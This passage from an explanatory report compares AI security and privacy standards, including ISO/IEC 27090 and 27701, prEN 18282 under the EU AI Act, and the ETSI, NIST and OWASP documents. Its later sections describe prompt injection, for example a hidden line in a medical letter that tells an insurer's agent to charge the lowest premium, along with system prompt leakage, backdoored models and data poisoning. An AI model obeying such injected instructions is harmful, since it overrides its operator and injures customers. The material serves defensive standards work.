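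Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much differential privacy can reduce a language model's performance. Google trained a model with one billion parameters from scratch at ε of at most 2, with a tiny allowed probability that the privacy guarantee fails. The model answered about 11 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against about 40 per cent for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two models were trained differently, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google judged VaultGemma's overall performance to be similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

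Google also prompted the model with 50-token openings from the model's training documents and found no sign that it could continue them from memory. An insurer worried about extraction attacks can weigh this benefit against the lost accuracy.

However, the guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person. If facts about Anna appear in four passages, the effective ε for her is roughly 8, which provides little protection according to the table. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27091 would have to determine what counts as one record before relying on such a figure.

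### Computing on hidden data

Two groups of cryptographic standards cover ways to use data without showing it to whoever does the computing. In secure multiparty computation, the subject of ISO/IEC 4922, several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs from one another. For example, two insurers might want to know their combined fraud losses, which are 30 and 50 million. Using arithmetic that drops the hundreds, the first splits 30 into 84 and 46, and the second splits 50 into 27 and 23. One server adds 84 and 27 to get 11, and another adds 46 and 23 to get 69. These results add up to 80, and neither server learns either insurer's figure unless the two servers collude. With more elaborate steps, the same approach can train a model on both companies' claims. Fully homomorphic encryption, the subject of ISO/IEC 28033, allows one party to compute on encrypted data. A customer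 could send an encrypted medical history to an insurer's model and receive an encrypted answer that only the customer can read.

In mid-2026, ISO listed the first two parts of ISO/IEC 4922 as published, and part 3 had completed its DIS vote. No part of ISO/IEC 28033 had been published. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 28033, on arithmetic with approximate numbers, had advanced furthest, to the FDIS stage. It is the part most relevant to neural networks, which tolerate small rounding errors. SC 27 had planned to publish all four parts of ISO/IEC 28033 by August 2026.

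Both techniques are far slower than ordinary computation, and multiparty computation also needs a lot of communication between the parties. This makes them easier to use for running a small model than for training a large one. They also don't prevent the finished result from revealing information. Two hospitals could train a model together without seeing each other's records, but an outsider could still use membership inference on it, so the hospitals would also need differential privacy.

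### ISO/IEC 27701 becomes independent

An organisation that wants a privacy certificate has to use ISO/IEC 27701, SC 27's requirements standard for managing privacy. The 2019 edition was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation needed an information security management system before it could add privacy management. SC 27 originally planned to keep this arrangement in the new edition, but ISO's central office rejected the final draft. In April 2024, SC 27 extended the project by nine months and changed its title and scope, noting that the central office required both changes. SC 27 removed the words "in the form of an extension" from the scope.

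The new edition of ISO/IEC 27701 came out on 14 October 2025, a year after the original deadline. The only main change listed in its foreword is that the document is now a stand-alone management system standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). The certification company DNV points out in *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* that organisations can now have their privacy management certified independently.

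ISO/IEC 27701 still requires an organisation to identify and document an information security programme, and it lists 15 subjects that the programme should address, from access control to cryptography. The organisation can run this programme under ISO/IEC 27001 but no longer has to. This helps small firms that could not afford two management systems, but a customer who sees only an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate can no longer assume that an auditor has checked the firm against ISO/IEC 27001.

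ISO/IEC 27701 now has a similar structure to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Both use ISO's common framework, with an annex of controls and a statement of applicability, and both require an organisation to determine its role. Under ISO/IEC 27701, an organisation can be a controller, which decides why and how to process PII, a processor, which acts for a controller, or both.

ISO/IEC 27701 and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap only in part. The privacy risk assessment in ISO/IEC 27701 must consider consequences for the people whose data the organisation processes as well as for the organisation itself. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 also covers harms unrelated to personal data, such as a pricing model overcharging poor districts. A payroll spreadsheet contains PII but no AI, so only ISO/IEC 27701 applies to it.

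Boyes (2026) points out that an employee who uploads client data to an outside AI service raises questions of security, privacy and AI governance at once. The source, *Connecting security, privacy, AI governance to reduce information risk*, is a press release for Galix, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, but the example is sound. Three separate teams could easily duplicate each other's investigation of the upload, or none might investigate because each assumes another team will.

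Organisations can use controls from ISO/IEC 27091 in a certified system because a note in ISO/IEC 27701 lets them take controls from any source. For example, an insurer could choose output filtering from ISO/IEC 27091 and record it in its statement of applicability. An auditor could then check that the filter exists and works as planned.

### The dispute over SC 44

While WG 5 was working on these standards, it was also defending its area of responsibility. In April 2024, SC 27 objected to a separate subcommittee on privacy by design, arguing that privacy and cybersecurity are inseparable in standards work because both depend on subjects such as cryptography and identity management. SC 27 recorded disapproval from three countries and abstentions from Brazil and Finland.

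The committee objected again in October. By then JTC 1 had an ad hoc group working on the proposal, and SC 27 complained that the group had excluded the chairs of the existing subcommittees. It feared that a focus on "consumer privacy" would narrow the subject, and that the new body would decide which existing privacy projects to take over. The United States and New Zealand disapproved again. Ireland, which had disapproved in April, abstained.

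SC 27 had an interest in keeping the work, but its worry about overstretched experts was real. In October 2024 Antonio Kung of France was an editor or co-editor of at least six SC 27 projects, including ISO/IEC 27091, and someone with that workload would hardly welcome more meetings. But a committee of security specialists may not be the best place to address consumers' concerns, and SC 27 did not explain in its two resolutions how it would bring more consumer representatives into the work.

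JTC 1 created SC 44, and ISO lists it and SC 27 as liaisons of each other. WG 5 has kept ISO/IEC 27091, but the boundary between the two committees' work may cause problems later. For instance, a talking toy that learns from a child's conversations is both a consumer product that needs privacy by design and an AI system that processes PII.

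## 2024–2026: the European standard for the AI Act and guidance from other bodies

ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091 are voluntary, but the European Union legally requires resistance to many of the same attacks. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. Apart from bans, the strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a model that sets individual health insurance premiums is high-risk, while one that estimates damage to a car from a photograph generally is not.

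### The duty in Article 15(5)

Under Article 15(5) of the Act, a high-risk system must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must choose security measures that suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

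The article does not specify how much resilience is enough or which tests a provider should run. The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards organisations write it, and the Commission assesses it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers may take a different approach, but they then have to show that their measures satisfy the law.

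In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for AI standards. The two European bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before the first of these rules would have applied. Article 15(5) now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including health insurance pricing. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, it applies from 2 August 2028.

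### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 27090

European standards can reference international standards or adopt them in full, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. ISO/IEC 27090 came out too late for the Commission's deadlines, but publishing it earlier would not have solved the problem. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the main obstacles. The brief does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

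One obstacle is that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. If guidance advised insurers to consider checking their training data for manipulation, one insurer could spend an afternoon on this and another three months, and both could reasonably say they had followed the advice. A requirement might oblige them to decide in advance which kinds of poisoning to test for and how much error to accept, and then to record the results, so that an assessor can check whether they complied.

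The JRC researchers also object that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the AI Act protects individuals. If an attacker poisoned a health insurer's model so that it overcharged people with diabetes, the insurer might lose a few customers or even earn more, so the attack could rank low in an assessment of the insurer's own losses. But some of the people affected might have to go without cover, and the AI Act requires a provider to take that harm seriously even if it costs the company nothing.

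Standards of international origin can still support the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that the European and international committees developed in parallel. The standard should support at least part of the Act's record-keeping duty. ISO/IEC 42001 went to a European ballot for direct adoption, but CEN and CENELEC do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

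For cybersecurity, the JRC researchers thought SC 27's ISO/IEC 27000 family would be most useful for the infrastructure an AI system runs on. They wanted a new standard for the AI-specific part, with security objectives and tests to verify them. They expected most objectives to apply to the whole system, because nobody can expect defences inside a model to work perfectly. For example, an insurer may be unable to stop its model from ever misreading a manipulated document, but it can require an employee to approve unusual prices.

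### The steps in prEN 18282

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, assigned the standard to its working group 5. The project began on 2 October 2024, according to DIN, and produced prEN 18282, a draft of about 55 pages. CEN-CENELEC have published its introduction, definitions and table of contents, but not the detailed requirements.

The main clauses lead a provider from a description of the system to a choice of measures. A health insurer that retrains its pricing model every month could work through them like this:

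1. **Circumstances.** The insurer describes how and where it uses the model, and which assets need protection. It notes that new applications enter the training data automatically.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** Nobody checks whether the applicants exist.
3. **Threats.** A dishonest broker could submit hundreds of invented applications to make the broker's real clients look cheap to insure.
4. **Risks.** The insurer estimates how likely this is and how much harm it would do, including to customers who end up paying more. It decides whether the risk is acceptable and feeds the result into its wider risk management for the AI system.
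5. **Measures.** If the risk is too high, the insurer selects measures to reduce it and tests them.

The clause on measures follows the list in Article 15(5) closely. Besides data poisoning and evasion, it covers:

- *Model poisoning* means tampering with the model itself or with a component trained by somebody else. A company that downloads a free model may download a backdoor with it.
- *Confidentiality attacks* include membership inference, model inversion and model theft, as well as attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions.
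- *Model flaws* are weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation. The draft is a little confused here, because its definition refers to a weakness that somebody exploits, while a note below it says flaws exist independently of attacks.

Each class has separate headings for the five kinds of measure. Against the broker, the insurer could *prevent* the attack by verifying applicants' identities and *detect* it by looking for unusual clusters of applications. It could *respond* by suspending retraining, and *resolve* the problem by deleting the false records and restoring an earlier model. It could *control* the damage by limiting how far any price may move in a month. "Control" has a narrower meaning here than in SC 27's standards, where all five would count as controls.

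The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, and it covers red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also includes what triggers testing during the life cycle and what the attacker is assumed to know. These assumptions matter because a model may withstand someone who can only use the insurer's website but fail against someone who has a copy of the model. The provider must also document every step from circumstances to test results and cover cybersecurity in the instructions for use.

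It is less certain how easily compliance can be checked. According to its scope statement, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. Providers will presumably set most numerical thresholds themselves. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they may also use another measure, provided they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because many defences are immature, but assessors will have to judge the quality of the justification rather than check a test result.

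### What the European draft takes from SC 27

The European standard adapts the draft definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090 and takes several more basic terms, including attack, confidentiality, integrity and availability, from SC 27's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 27000. An annex recommends that organisations include AI in their information security management system, the subject of ISO/IEC 27001.

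None of this makes SC 27's standards compulsory. A standard can make another document binding by listing it as a normative reference, but prEN 18282 has no normative references. A provider could therefore comply with prEN 18282 without reading ISO/IEC 27090, though the latter's explanations of attacks would probably help.

The European standard keeps SC 27's older view of risk in one place, its definition of cybersecurity risk. CEN-CENELEC define this as potential "loss or disruption", with a note based on ISO/IEC 27000 about harm "to an organization". The standard separately includes the AI Act's definition of risk, which concerns the probability and severity of harm, and its introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. Still, a provider that relied only on the cybersecurity definition could make the mistake that the JRC researchers warned about.

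JTC 21 also has a work item called "Contributions towards ISO/IEC 27090", which the AI Standards Hub lists as JT021030. The item for prEN 18282 is JT021029, so the committee probably registered the two together. JT021030 has no European standard number in the list. Judging by its title, it was meant to organise European input into SC 27's text rather than to produce a second European standard. If so, the two groups could exchange ideas while drafting.

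### The enquiry and the fast track

prEN 18282 entered its public enquiry, the European stage for national votes and comments, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. Comments in Germany closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result. When the enquiry opened, the catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

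That date depends on skipping the formal vote that European standards normally need after the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that urgent AI standards could skip it if the enquiry went well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters then leave the comments for the next version, which JTC 21 begins preparing immediately after publication. This saves time, but providers may have to use a text that still has known faults.

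A favourable vote is not guaranteed. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 after attracting 1,288 comments. According to ETUC, too few national members voted in favour, and the draft also missed a threshold weighted by population. (SC 27 does not weight votes by population.) The drafters revised it, and in October it became the first AI standard cited in the Official Journal, according to CEN-CENELEC. With a similar delay of about nine months, prEN 18282 would still be ready before December 2027, but providers would have much less time to apply it.

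The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Access to the texts is a related problem, since DIN charged at least 149.80 euros for the draft of prEN 18282, although the finished standard is meant to help companies obey a public law.

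### ETSI, NIST and OWASP

Other bodies have published free AI security documents. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards organisation, issued technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, building on a British government code of practice. It contains 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI then turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223, and the Slovenian national version appeared in January 2026. The September 2025 draft of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) was only 16 pages long. It excludes systems that academics build purely for research.

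EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, although the letters "EN" may lead buyers to think it is. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC. A provider can use EN 304 223 to improve security, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, known as AI 100-2, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks and defences and define the terms. The document does not tell organisations which measures to adopt. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of control overlays that would. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies already use, and adapts them to a particular situation. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, AI developers, and both single agents and groups of agents, which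 are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments.

OWASP publishes ranked lists of the ten most important risks. Its list for applications built on large language models first appeared in 2023, and a separate list for agents followed in December 2025.

| Document | Type and status | Price | Speed of revision | Agents | Can someone assess conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
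| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance; published October 2026 | Final draft from €233.60 in Germany | Review normally within five years | No clause or annex of their own | No |
| prEN 18282 | Requirements; draft | Draft from €149.80 in Germany | Next version planned immediately under the fast track | No clause of their own; a short section on generative AI | Yes, once published |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements; published | Free | About eight months from specification to European standard | General rules on permissions and oversight | Yes, but no presumption under the AI Act |
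| NIST AI 100-2 | Taxonomy; published | Free | 14 months between the 2024 and 2025 editions | Short discussion | No |
| NIST overlays | Sets of controls; proposed August 2025 | Free | Too early to tell | Separate overlays for one agent and for several | Yes, with the methods for SP 800-53 |
| OWASP lists | Awareness lists; published | Free | 15 months between the 2023 and 2025 language model lists | A separate list | No |

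The documents that are produced more quickly mostly have less formal authority. OWASP can change its list without waiting for dozens of countries to vote, but no regulator has to accept the list.

### Prompt injection in each document

CEN-CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection separately. For example, suppose a health insurer uses an AI agent to read applicants' medical letters and issue policies. If an applicant hides a line in a letter telling the agent to charge the lowest premium, that is indirect prompt injection under the CEN-CENELEC definition.

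Despite these definitions, prompt injection is not one of the five classes in prEN 18282. The threats to generative AI share about a page, without separate headings for measures such as prevention and detection. This gap comes from the law. Much of the list in Article 15(5) dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and prompt injection was not named until 2022. A provider could treat the hidden line as evasion, since it is a crafted input that makes the model err. ISO/IEC 27090 is clearer because it covers prompt injection as a separate attack.

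Vassilev and colleagues at NIST also separate direct from indirect attacks, depending on whether the attacker is the system's user or someone who controls material it reads. Their broad category of "direct prompting attacks" includes getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. prEN 18282 classifies this as a confidentiality attack, while OWASP's 2025 list gives it a separate entry, "system prompt leakage", so security teams using different documents could file the same incident under three different headings.

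OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks for language models. Its description includes accidents, while the European definitions require an attacker. In one of OWASP's examples, a company hides an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a language model to polish a CV. For agents, OWASP ranks "agent goal hijack" first, which covers injected instructions that change the agent's goal.

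ETSI's standard mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from ordinary software, but deals with it mainly through general duties, such as giving a system that connects to other systems only the permissions it needs. NIST and OWASP both warn that no known defence stops every injection, and CEN-CENELEC accept that no measure can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The documents lead to much the same practical advice for the insurer, which is to filter the letters but also require an employee to approve any unusually cheap policy before the agent issues it.

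### The MOSAIC meeting

On 21 April 2026 several of these bodies met in Arlington, near Washington, to coordinate their work. OWASP's AI Exchange convened the meeting, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-hosted it. They formed a group called MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination.

The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists MOSAIC's founders as OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Members of the International Telecommunication Union and the Aspen Institute also attended. Neither SANS nor MOSAIC lists SC 27, ISO, ETSI or CEN-CENELEC among the participants.

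SC 27 still had an indirect connection through the AI Exchange, a contributor to ISO/IEC 27090. The Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, led the meeting and co-edits the European standard. OWASP has also set up a group to connect its guidance with ISO standards such as the 27000 series, as described in its *ISO Liaison Working Group*.

MOSAIC's members plan to agree on common definitions of safety, security and risk, and to use GitHub, a public platform, to exchange information about their projects. The AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across standards. This could help with problems such as the three labels for leaked instructions, but the members remain independent, so none of them has to change its definitions. SC 27 would find it hard to work this openly, because ISO sells its standards and shares its drafts mainly with national bodies and liaisons.
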